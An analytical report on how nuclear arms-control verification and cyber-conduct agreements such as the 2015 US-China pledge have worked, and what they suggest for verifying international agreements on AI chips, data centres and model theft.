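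Soviet negotiators rejected inspections because they feared espionage (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The only authorised checks were national technical means, a state's own remote monitoring systems, such as satellites. Satellites could count launchers because missile silos are large and take a long time to dig. Each government also promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. Later versions of this rule banned jamming satellites and hanging nets over mobile missiles. The rule is among the least burdensome in arms control, and the chief American negotiator of a later treaty remembered it as one of the easiest points to settle.

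Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads, three on the American Minuteman III and up to ten on the largest Soviet missile. The Soviet stockpile more than doubled between 1972 and the mid-1980s, when the world total peaked at about 70,000, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. SALT I slowed the building of launchers, but the race continued in warheads. The limit on defences probably did more good, because it removed one reason to build more missiles.

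### Research that ran ahead of the treaties

Both governments needed years of research before they could trust a limit on nuclear tests. In 1958 experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban, but new data soon showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. The Pentagon's research agency responded in 1959 with Project Vela, which paid for seismometers to detect underground tests, ground instruments for high-altitude explosions, and satellites for explosions in space. Vela's seismologists equipped more than 100 stations in about 60 countries with identical instruments.

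In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The governments were willing to sign shortly before the first Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear tests, were in orbit. The satellites were launched a week after the treaty took effect.

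Underground tests took much longer to restrict. A 1974 treaty limited them to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Senate did not approve it for 16 years. American officials suspected that Soviet tests exceeded the limit. Much of the disagreement came from geology. Seismic waves travel more efficiently beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than beneath the one in Nevada, so an analyst who judged Soviet explosions by the Nevada scale would overestimate their size.

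In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists brought their instruments to Nevada in August and measured an American nuclear explosion, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. They compared seismic readings with measurements from a cable buried beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing gives the size of the explosion. The two governments signed detailed verification rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

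The time from research to a working treaty varied a great deal.

| Method | Research began | First treaty in force that relied on it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting explosions in space | 1959 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 4 |
| Photographing launchers by satellite | 1958 | SALT I, 1972 | 14 |
| Measuring underground explosions | 1959 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1990 | 31 |

Good monitoring technology does not guarantee that a treaty will come into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a network of about 300 sensor stations, which has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. The treaty has still not come into force, because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

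### Inspectors at the missile bases

Soviet attitudes to inspection changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that were staffed around the clock and connected by a direct link. The centres handled routine notices, and leaders kept the hotline for crises. From 1988 each side used the centres to give at least 24 hours' warning of a long-range missile launch, so that a test would not look like an attack.

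The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty followed in December 1987 and banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Each government gave the other a list of its missiles, with their locations and dimensions. Inspectors checked the lists, watched the destruction and then made short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and ten a year towards the end. As Baker describes, they mostly counted things and measured them with simple tools. At a few missile plants, 30 foreign monitors lived next to the perimeter and checked any departing vehicle large enough to hide a banned missile.

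Those inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate, since it detected the violation. But Russia still did not give up the missile.

START I, which the two powers signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) quotes the Defense Department describing the treaty's cuts as the largest in the history of arms control. The two sides also exchanged data from missile flight tests, which helped each work out how many warheads a new missile could carry. But they generally assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, however many each missile actually carried.

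New START, signed in 2010, replaced that assumption with a count. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, on some visits they picked one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the number remained obvious. Inspectors therefore learned the number of warheads and very little else. Inspections of AI chips would need to be roughly like this, confirming one fact while revealing very little else.

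The governments also exchanged full data on their forces twice a year and sent notices whenever a missile or bomber entered or left service. The notices averaged five or six a day, according to the Russian International Affairs Council. Both countries met the limits by early 2018, and after that the treaty mainly stopped them from expanding their forces again.

### Reactors and germs

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors weigh, sample, seal and film it. They check it every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly it could be made into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90 per cent chance of noticing if enough for one bomb has disappeared, an amount the agency puts at eight kilograms for plutonium. This work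 cost about $150 million in 2022.

Baker found no case of a state trying to take that much from a declared site under the agency's full safeguards. States that wanted to cheat used secret sites instead, as Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all did while under the basic safeguards. Inspectors missed these sites because they had little authority beyond declared ones. The discovery of Iraq's programme in the early 1990s shocked governments into writing a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location. The agency still relies on national intelligence services to tell it where to look.

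Seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none acquired them as a member. North Korea, which did acquire them, announced its withdrawal first. The treaty's safeguards therefore seem to have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, although they could not stop a government that was prepared to leave.

Biological arms control went much worse. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its secret programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The truth came out only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted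 it in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. He gave up that belief after touring American sites in December 1991. Without verification, the treaty had therefore neither exposed the Soviet violation nor reassured Soviet scientists about the United States.

### How New START ended

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia refused to restart them in 2022. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, it would not resume unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms talks. The United States responded to the suspension by withholding its own data and refusing Russian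 inspections.

With less information, the U.S. State Department (2025) could soon no longer give totals for Russian forces. It believed that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but could not be sure. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this assessment came from national technical means. Remote monitoring could therefore rule out a large build-up of missiles, but could not replace inspectors checking the warheads on individual missiles.

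New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear powers without binding limits on their long-range weapons for the first time in decades. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, and then asked for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Russia said it would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). American officials want China in the next agreement, but China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. A senior State Department official, asked whether Washington and Moscow were quietly observing the old limits, said he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL.

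By September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

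The United States and Russia could both expand their arsenals quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if each side fully loaded its missiles and bombers. American bombers could take on weapons within days or weeks, while submarines would need many months and empty silos would take years to refill. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists the United States, France and Britain among countries that have decided to enlarge their arsenals. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) summarises a July interview in which Russia's ambassador in Geneva was more cautious, saying that Washington was ready to use its reserve capacity but was not yet talking about more warheads.

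As a stopgap, Lewis (2026) suggests in *The 700 Club* that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number. At the last exchange of data, in September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia had 540. Lewis estimates China's total at about 492, or 642 if it filled every silo. Satellites could check the pledge without inspectors. Lewis acknowledges that it would have the same weakness as SALT I, because the number of warheads could still grow.

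### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives treaties part of the credit. Treaties between Washington and Moscow limited missiles, launchers and deployed weapons, but none required either side to dismantle its warheads. Some of the largest cuts happened without a treaty. In autumn 1991, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through matching announcements, with no inspections.

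Sceptics conclude that agreements mostly record what states already want. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that rivals hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related point about treaties in general in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that states often comply because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway.

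The Moscow Treaty of 2002 fits that description. It had no verification of its own, its limits applied for a single day, and American intelligence expected Russia to comply because a larger arsenal would cost too much. Lewis, whom Baker quotes, called it "domestic political theater". The Russian International Affairs Council says that both countries were already cutting faster than the START treaties required.

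Historians also have doubts about SALT. James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) shows that Congress was turning against missile defence before President Nixon agreed to limit it, so Nixon gave up something he might have lost anyway. John Maurer's *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) finds that some American officials saw the talks as a way to steer the competition towards technologies where the United States led.

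In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu used statistics to test the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They accounted for the fact that states with no interest in nuclear weapons are more likely to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue them. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between American and Soviet scientists helped bring about Soviet restraint, including on nuclear testing, which would mean that cooperation changed what the Soviet government wanted.

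The INF Treaty is the hardest case for the sceptics. Both sides had modern missiles in service, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. It is hard to imagine either side disarming alone. Gorbachev's wish to end the confrontation came first, but the treaty gave each side a way to disarm without trusting the other.

Treaties also affected what each side planned to build. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both countries planned their modernisation programmes assuming that neither would exceed New START's limits. Without that assurance, planners have to prepare for the worst. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, Albertson (2026) argues that this kind of knowledge matters most and proposes centring the next treaty on inspections and information sharing instead of numerical limits.

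Judging by this record, agreements probably made restraint last longer where some will to hold back existed, but rarely created that will. They made it safer for each side to be careful, much as evidence of a careful rival does in the stag hunt. Research on verification mattered because the will did not last long. Gorbachev was in power for under seven years, and negotiators could finish three major agreements in that time partly because scientists had been working on verification methods for decades.

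The expiry of New START is a partial test of whether the treaty restrained the United States and Russia. If they would have limited themselves anyway, their arsenals should stay near the treaty's limits. Ten months is too short to tell, because loading submarines and silos is slow, and China's expansion makes the result harder to interpret. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which opposed an extension, cites Pentagon estimates that China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035. If the United States now expands its arsenal, it may be responding to China rather than to the loss of the treaty.

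### How AI differs from missiles

Unlike missiles, which are large and can't be copied, model weights are files, so a treaty would have to count chips or data centres instead. These are harder to count than silos: Cottier and Bye's highest estimate for the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia was almost four times their lowest. A limit on chips would also share a flaw with SALT I, which limited launchers but let engineers put more warheads on each one. Engineers can get more capability from each chip by improving their algorithms.

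The supply chain is more encouraging. Baker notes that obtaining weapons-grade uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in building a bomb, which is why the IAEA concentrates on it. Similarly, few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Chips do not give off radiation that inspectors could detect, and smugglers already move them across borders. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, while a bomb takes a few kilograms of plutonium, so inspectors could miss some crates of chips and still detect a secret programme. That margin for error will shrink if developers learn to train such models with fewer chips.

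AI compares worst with nuclear weapons in how easily tests can be detected. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, and radar can follow a missile in flight. Baker points out that anyone developing a missile banned by the INF Treaty would have had to fly it at forbidden ranges, so watching the sky might have been enough to detect a violation. AI has no equivalent event. Satellite images can show that a data centre is drawing power, but not whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

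The IAEA's experience suggests that private ownership of AI is manageable, even though it looks like another serious difference from missiles, which armies owned. Its inspectors work inside commercial nuclear plants, whose owners also worry about trade secrets. During the original negotiations, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased that fear by volunteering their own civilian plants for inspection.

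The difference in speed is much harder to overcome. The START I talks took nine years, which was tolerable because the missiles they covered stayed in service for decades. AI developers catch up with each other within months, so a treaty that named particular models or skills would be out of date before anyone ratified it. Negotiators would do better to limit what changes more slowly, such as data centres and chip production, or to let inspectors update the technical rules without a new treaty.

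### What Baker concluded, and what has changed since

Baker's study considers in detail one kind of agreement, which would set rules for training large models with thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. The study compares each likely obstacle with one that nuclear negotiators overcame.

The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were and let inspectors stand beside warheads, so companies' fears for their secrets need not rule out AI inspections. Rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as the IAEA's nuclear inspections, or less. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, so AI verification could start small despite its lack of precedent. Baker therefore recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing what is on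 them, and starting a limited verification system that governments can expand quickly once they want to.

The argument is persuasive about overcoming each obstacle separately, but less so about overcoming all of them at once in a few years, since nuclear negotiators took decades. Baker concedes that governments probably care less about AI security than they did about nuclear war and would accept less cost and intrusion. The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, but very few states are known to have tried to cheat them, and any successful cheating might still be secret.

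Some of the technical preparation has begun since 2023. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which attaches monitoring devices to the network of a rack of Nvidia chips and repeats some of the computation to check it. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both projects rely more on equipment around the chips than Baker's proposal did. Engineers also want to prove more than they did in 2023, for example that a data centre is running only finished models, or that a model doing AI research inside a company has passed agreed tests.

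Amodo, which has a commercial interest in comparing AI verification to nuclear verification, names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as its inspirations. It dates the field of AI verification to the spring of 2020. Six years into Vela, researchers had satellites in orbit and seismometers around the world, but it took another 25 years to get a treaty on underground tests that both sides trusted. AI verification may move faster because it can draw on existing work in computer security and cryptography. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing the technology, which suggests that some companies would cooperate.

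On-site inspections have become harder to agree politically. Baker still treated New START's inspections as a working model, although they had already stopped. The Federation of American Scientists now considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory in the near future. It suggests "cooperative technical means", under which states would use government or commercial satellites to count each other's missiles and bombers. This could work for objects that are visible from above, but an AI agreement would need inspectors or trusted devices inside buildings. Lewis observes that even verifying deep cuts in warheads would take inspections beyond anything China has accepted.

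## Have agreements to restrain cyber operations changed what states do?

Software for breaking into a rival's network is harder to inspect than a missile silo, because programmers can write it in any office and it often stops working once the rival has seen it. No treaty limits how many such tools a state may have. Governments have instead made promises about their conduct and set up channels for asking each other about incidents. Several of these arrangements are more than ten years old, so there is now a record to judge them by.

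### Why nobody counts cyber weapons

The best cyber weapons rely on flaws that the maker of the target software does not know about. Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, exploited four such flaws in Microsoft Windows, and Microsoft fixed all four after researchers discovered the program in 2010. Unlike missiles, which still work after inspectors have counted them, cyber tools would lose their value if a government showed them to inspectors, because software makers could then fix the flaws.

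Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, list further obstacles to such agreements. States cannot compare their cyber strength, because code is easy to copy and many tools work against only one target. Techniques also change too quickly for a treaty to keep up.

The hardest obstacle to these agreements is checking that states comply. Since malicious software can sit on any computer, inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, and would learn where those networks were weak. A state could check by spying instead, but unlike watching missiles by satellite, this would mean entering the other state's networks. A government that finds an intruder there cannot easily tell whether the intruder is monitoring a treaty, gathering ordinary intelligence or preparing an attack, so verification could cause the crisis that the treaty was meant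 to prevent.

Ben Buchanan built a general theory on this problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). Attacking a target such as a power grid takes months of preparation inside its network, so a government that wants the option in wartime has to break in during peacetime. Governments also break in to defend themselves. Buchanan describes how America's National Security Agency (NSA) penetrated the systems of Chinese hackers and learned whom they planned to target. The victim sees much the same thing in either case, and since a wrong guess could be disastrous, it has reason to assume the worst. In an ordinary security dilemma, a state alarms its rival by what it builds at home, whereas here the defensive step takes place inside the rival's networks.

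Buchanan's theory probably overstates the danger in quiet times. Governments have discovered thousands of intrusions since the 1990s, and no known war has started over one. They have usually responded with protests, sanctions or criminal charges. The theory is more convincing in a crisis over another issue, such as Taiwan, when officials already fear an attack.

Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an operation, has improved a great deal but can still take months. According to the security company FireEye, its analysts almost never find conclusive proof, so they collect clues such as the language settings in the code, the hours the hackers keep and the servers they reuse. A careful intruder can fake some of these. A government that publicly names the attacker may also reveal how it identified them.

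Governments also tolerate spying because they all do it. In 2015 American officials found that hackers they believed were Chinese had taken the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel agency. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, publicly admitted that the United States would have done the same given the chance. A promise from any major power to stop all intrusions would have little credibility.

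The remaining option is to limit how states use their cyber tools. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach* reports on a literature review and specialist interviews by Helene Pleil and colleagues, who concluded that traditional arms control does not suit cyber tools well and that states might do better to define and punish particular uses. The United States and China had already tried something like this.

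### The pledge against stealing trade secrets

Presidents Obama and Xi announced their agreement in Washington on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). They also promised timely replies to each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, a ministerial dialogue twice a year, and a hotline for problems with those requests.

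The pledge was narrow. It left both governments free to spy on each other for national security, so the theft of the personnel records would not have broken it. It required almost no change from the United States, since Obama said at the announcement that the American government did not spy for commercial gain. It provided for no inspections or penalties. But China made the pledge under pressure, as news reports in the weeks before the visit said that the administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese individuals and companies.

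The best data on what happened next come from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016). The company examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked in China's interests, and counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly count fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers quoted in Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

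But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Activity dipped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassment. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one event in a much longer change.

American pressure could explain the timing. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, the first such charges against employees of a foreign government, and the decline started around then. Xi's reforms could explain it too. He was bringing the army's scattered hacking units under central control, while his anti-corruption campaign punished officers who used state resources for private business. At the end of 2015 he moved cyber operations into a new branch of the armed forces. FireEye thought both causes had played a part, along with public exposure of Chinese hacking.

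Although the pledge covered only the United States and China, break-ins also fell across the 25 other places in FireEye's data. China made similar promises to Britain and the G20 later in 2015, but these also came after the decline had begun. A fall in so many places at once suggests a change inside China more than a specific concession to Washington, though American pressure may have helped to cause that change.

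The thieves may instead have got better at hiding. FireEye could count only the break-ins it detected, mostly through its customers and investigations. If the work had passed from easily detected army units to more careful hackers, the count would have fallen even if the theft continued. Later charges give this some support, because the defendants in 2014 were soldiers, while those in a major 2018 case allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. But better hiding alone is unlikely to explain a 90 per cent drop. Dozens of groups would have had to become nearly undetectable within two years, and FireEye saw no coordinated change of methods among those it could still follow.

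Even the break-ins that FireEye saw after the pledge did not clearly violate it. Thirteen groups were still active against companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. FireEye's report describes ten sets of intrusions from this period. Intruders stole passwords and gathered data for removal, but FireEye did not say it had seen a company's files leave the network in any of the ten. Some intruders targeted navigation technology, which is useful to both armies and companies, so proving a violation would have required proving what the Chinese government intended to do with it.

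In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two members of the Chinese group APT10 with hacking firms that manage other companies' computer systems, which gave them access to clients in at least a dozen countries. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said that this violated China's 2015 commitment. Britain also accused China of breaking its promises to London and the G20, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). China denied the charges. Prosecutors dated the campaign from about 2014, so in this case the theft may never have stopped, although American officials often describe it as having resumed.

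By then relations had deteriorated. The dialogue on cybercrime met in October 2017 and then lapsed. Morrison's memo for the Senate Finance Committee, *China’s Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*, records that cyber theft had become one of the issues in an American trade investigation, which led to tariffs on China.

The pledge probably did a little good. It gave Chinese leaders a reason to continue a reform they had already begun, and it gave American officials an agreed standard to cite in later complaints. It does not show that a promise would have worked without threats, because the threat of sanctions came first.

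### Lines between Washington and Moscow

At a summit in Northern Ireland in June 2013, Obama and Putin agreed on three channels between the United States and Russia, intended to prevent misunderstandings rather than theft. Their national computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already sent notices of missile launches, would also relay questions about cyber incidents. A secure telephone line would connect senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin in a crisis. A joint working group was meant to meet regularly, but the United States suspended it after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

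The best-known use of these arrangements came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. According to the Washington Post's *Obama's secret struggle to punish Russia for Putin's election assault* (2017), the administration used the nuclear centres' link to tell Russia that it had detected Russian activity against election systems and would regard interference as unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation.

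The secure line therefore worked, but it was designed for incidents that neither side wanted. A government that has ordered an operation will not admit to it just because the other side asks. American officials saw no attempt to alter votes on election day. Some of them credited the warnings, but nobody outside Moscow knows whether Russia had planned such an attempt.

The next attempt concerned criminals. In May 2021 a gang that American officials believed was operating from Russia forced the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The gang used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In Geneva that June, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack, and the two agreed that their experts would discuss it. The list was the American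 government's standard one, which was broad enough to include shopping centres and farms.

For months little seemed to change. Another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, hit hundreds of businesses in July, and Biden called Putin to complain. Then in January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had raided REvil at the request of the United States and detained 14 people. An American official said one of them was responsible for the pipeline attack. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later. The talks ended, and a Russian official said Washington had closed the channel. A Russian court still sentenced four of the REvil suspects in 2024, to between four and a half and six years in prison.

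The arrests are some of the best evidence that talking about cyber operations can change behaviour, because Russia acted on a specific request and gained little except goodwill. But the timing suggests that Moscow may have wanted that goodwill because it was about to invade Ukraine. Either way, the cooperation lasted only as long as both governments had other reasons to keep talking.

### The rule against attacking infrastructure

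In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for behaviour in peacetime. Under these norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, should respond to requests for help, report software flaws responsibly, and not attack each other's computer emergency teams. The most important norm is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair its service to the public, through cyber operations that violate international law.

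Five months later, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. They attacked Kyiv's supply in December 2016. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks. The attacks were a clear test of the norm, which Russia had helped to write and broke within five months.

The Chinese operation that American agencies call Volt Typhoon is a more awkward case. Microsoft revealed it in May 2023, after finding intruders in the networks of organisations in Guam, which has important American bases, and elsewhere in the United States. The intruders were hard to spot because they mostly used administrative tools already on the computers. In February 2024 American agencies and several allies said that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept its access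 to some of them for at least five years. Because the targets had little value for spying, the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war.

No one has reported Volt Typhoon switching anything off. The UN norm forbids damage and impairment, so a lawyer could argue that China has not broken it. This illustrates Buchanan's problem, because the preparation alarms the victim but the norm does not cover it. China publicly denies involvement, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an admission and a warning.

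In 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling software inside Russia's power grid. A rule against such preparations would restrict the United States too. Governments want these cyber options for the same reason they want missiles, and a state that gave up the cyber options would need to know that its rival had done the same.

Salt Typhoon, another operation that American officials attribute to China, was mostly espionage. By the end of 2024 officials had found it in at least nine American telephone and internet companies. The hackers collected records of who had called whom, listened to some calls by senior political figures, and got into the systems the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 the FBI said the operation had reached some 200 American companies and 80 countries. Telephone networks are critical infrastructure,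 but they kept working, so the infrastructure norm did not clearly apply.

The United States responded by sanctioning a Chinese company in January 2025. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that Washington had shelved plans to punish the Ministry of State Security itself, to protect a trade truce. If an intrusion on this scale does not justify a trade dispute, smaller violations of a voluntary norm are unlikely to bring heavy penalties.

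Like the 2015 pledge, the norms are still useful to diplomats as a common vocabulary for complaints. There is much less evidence that the norms have stopped an attack that a major power wanted to carry out.

### Directories and a permanent forum

Confidence-building measures are the usual substitute when arms control is out of reach, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) argue in *Confidence Building Measures*. The most developed set belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China. It adopted eleven measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. Members name an official others can contact about a cyber incident, exchange their strategies and views on threats, and may ask for consultations if an incident could cause political or military tension.

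There is good evidence that officials maintain this network, but little evidence that rivals rely on it. interface's *Cyber confidence building measures* describes regional arrangements as especially durable, partly because they bring together neighbours on bad terms. But most of the visible activity is meetings, training and checks that contacts still answer. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, surveyed existing directories and found that contact details go out of date and that only a few of the offices running the directories test how quickly people respond. There is no well-documented case of Russia and Ukraine using the OSCE network to calm an incident, despite years of Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks.

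The UN has set up a worldwide directory of national contacts for cyber crises. A UN report first mentioned such contacts in 2013, another proposed a directory in 2015, and governments agreed to create one in 2022. When it opened in May 2024, 92 states had named contacts. More than 120 have now joined, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*.

UN officials test the directory by sending an email and asking for confirmation within 24 hours (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). They also ran the first simulation exercises in March 2025. A reply within a day is fast enough for coordinating repairs, but too slow for a standoff in which officials have a few hours to decide whether they are under attack. States have not yet agreed on even a voluntary template for messages. The European Union's statement on the EEAS website recommends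 the directory mainly for states that have no other means of contact, so the directory would add little between the United States and China unless their other channels had failed.

Dominioni also shows which ideas governments debated but did not adopt. A few states proposed measures to make cyber capabilities more transparent, but no others supported them. Some states objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on another state's actions, including by accusing it of an attack. China and several European countries wanted a shared measure on reporting software flaws, but it was left out of the final eight measures, which are mostly dialogue, training and voluntary exchanges of documents.

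The working group behind these measures finished on 11 July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirmed the eleven norms and expressed serious concern about growing attacks on critical infrastructure. All the states present accepted it, which was an achievement given how bad relations were. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, welcomes the agreement but says that negotiators weakened the language on putting the norms into practice.

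The report also created a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. Russia used it to call for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Many other states think the existing norms are enough if governments follow them. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that the new forum has inherited this dispute, along with a consensus rule that gives every state a veto. States had already used a similar veto to block 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, without having to give reasons. Since private companies run most of the networks, these exclusions are a serious loss of expertise.

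Two smaller groups under the Mechanism, one on specific threats and one on training, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. EU Cyber Direct expects modest results from the forum, such as making the directory useful in a crisis. It also sees an opening for AI, because the diplomat who chairs the Mechanism co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance. A body that took 11 years to go from first mentioning contacts to having a working directory is unlikely to keep pace with AI, and Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, observes that technology and great-power rivalry have already outpaced its norms.

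### A pledge not to steal or attack AI

On 8 September 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

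Anyone with an account can distil a model by putting questions to it, without breaking in. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but the 2015 pledge probably would not cover it. "Awareness" is also weaker than the knowing support that the pledge forbids. The pledge's wording fits other threats to AI poorly too.

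| Act | Does the 2015 wording cover it? | Likeliest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking a developer and copying its model weights | Only if the purpose is commercial | Unusual outgoing traffic, or a suspiciously similar model elsewhere |
| An employee carrying secrets out | Doubtful, unless it involves hacking | Records of who opened which files |
| Distillation through false accounts | Probably not | Groups of accounts asking related questions |
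| Hiding access inside an AI data centre | No | Discovery of the intruder, whose purpose stays unclear |
| Sabotaging the training of a model | No | Failures that engineers cannot otherwise explain |

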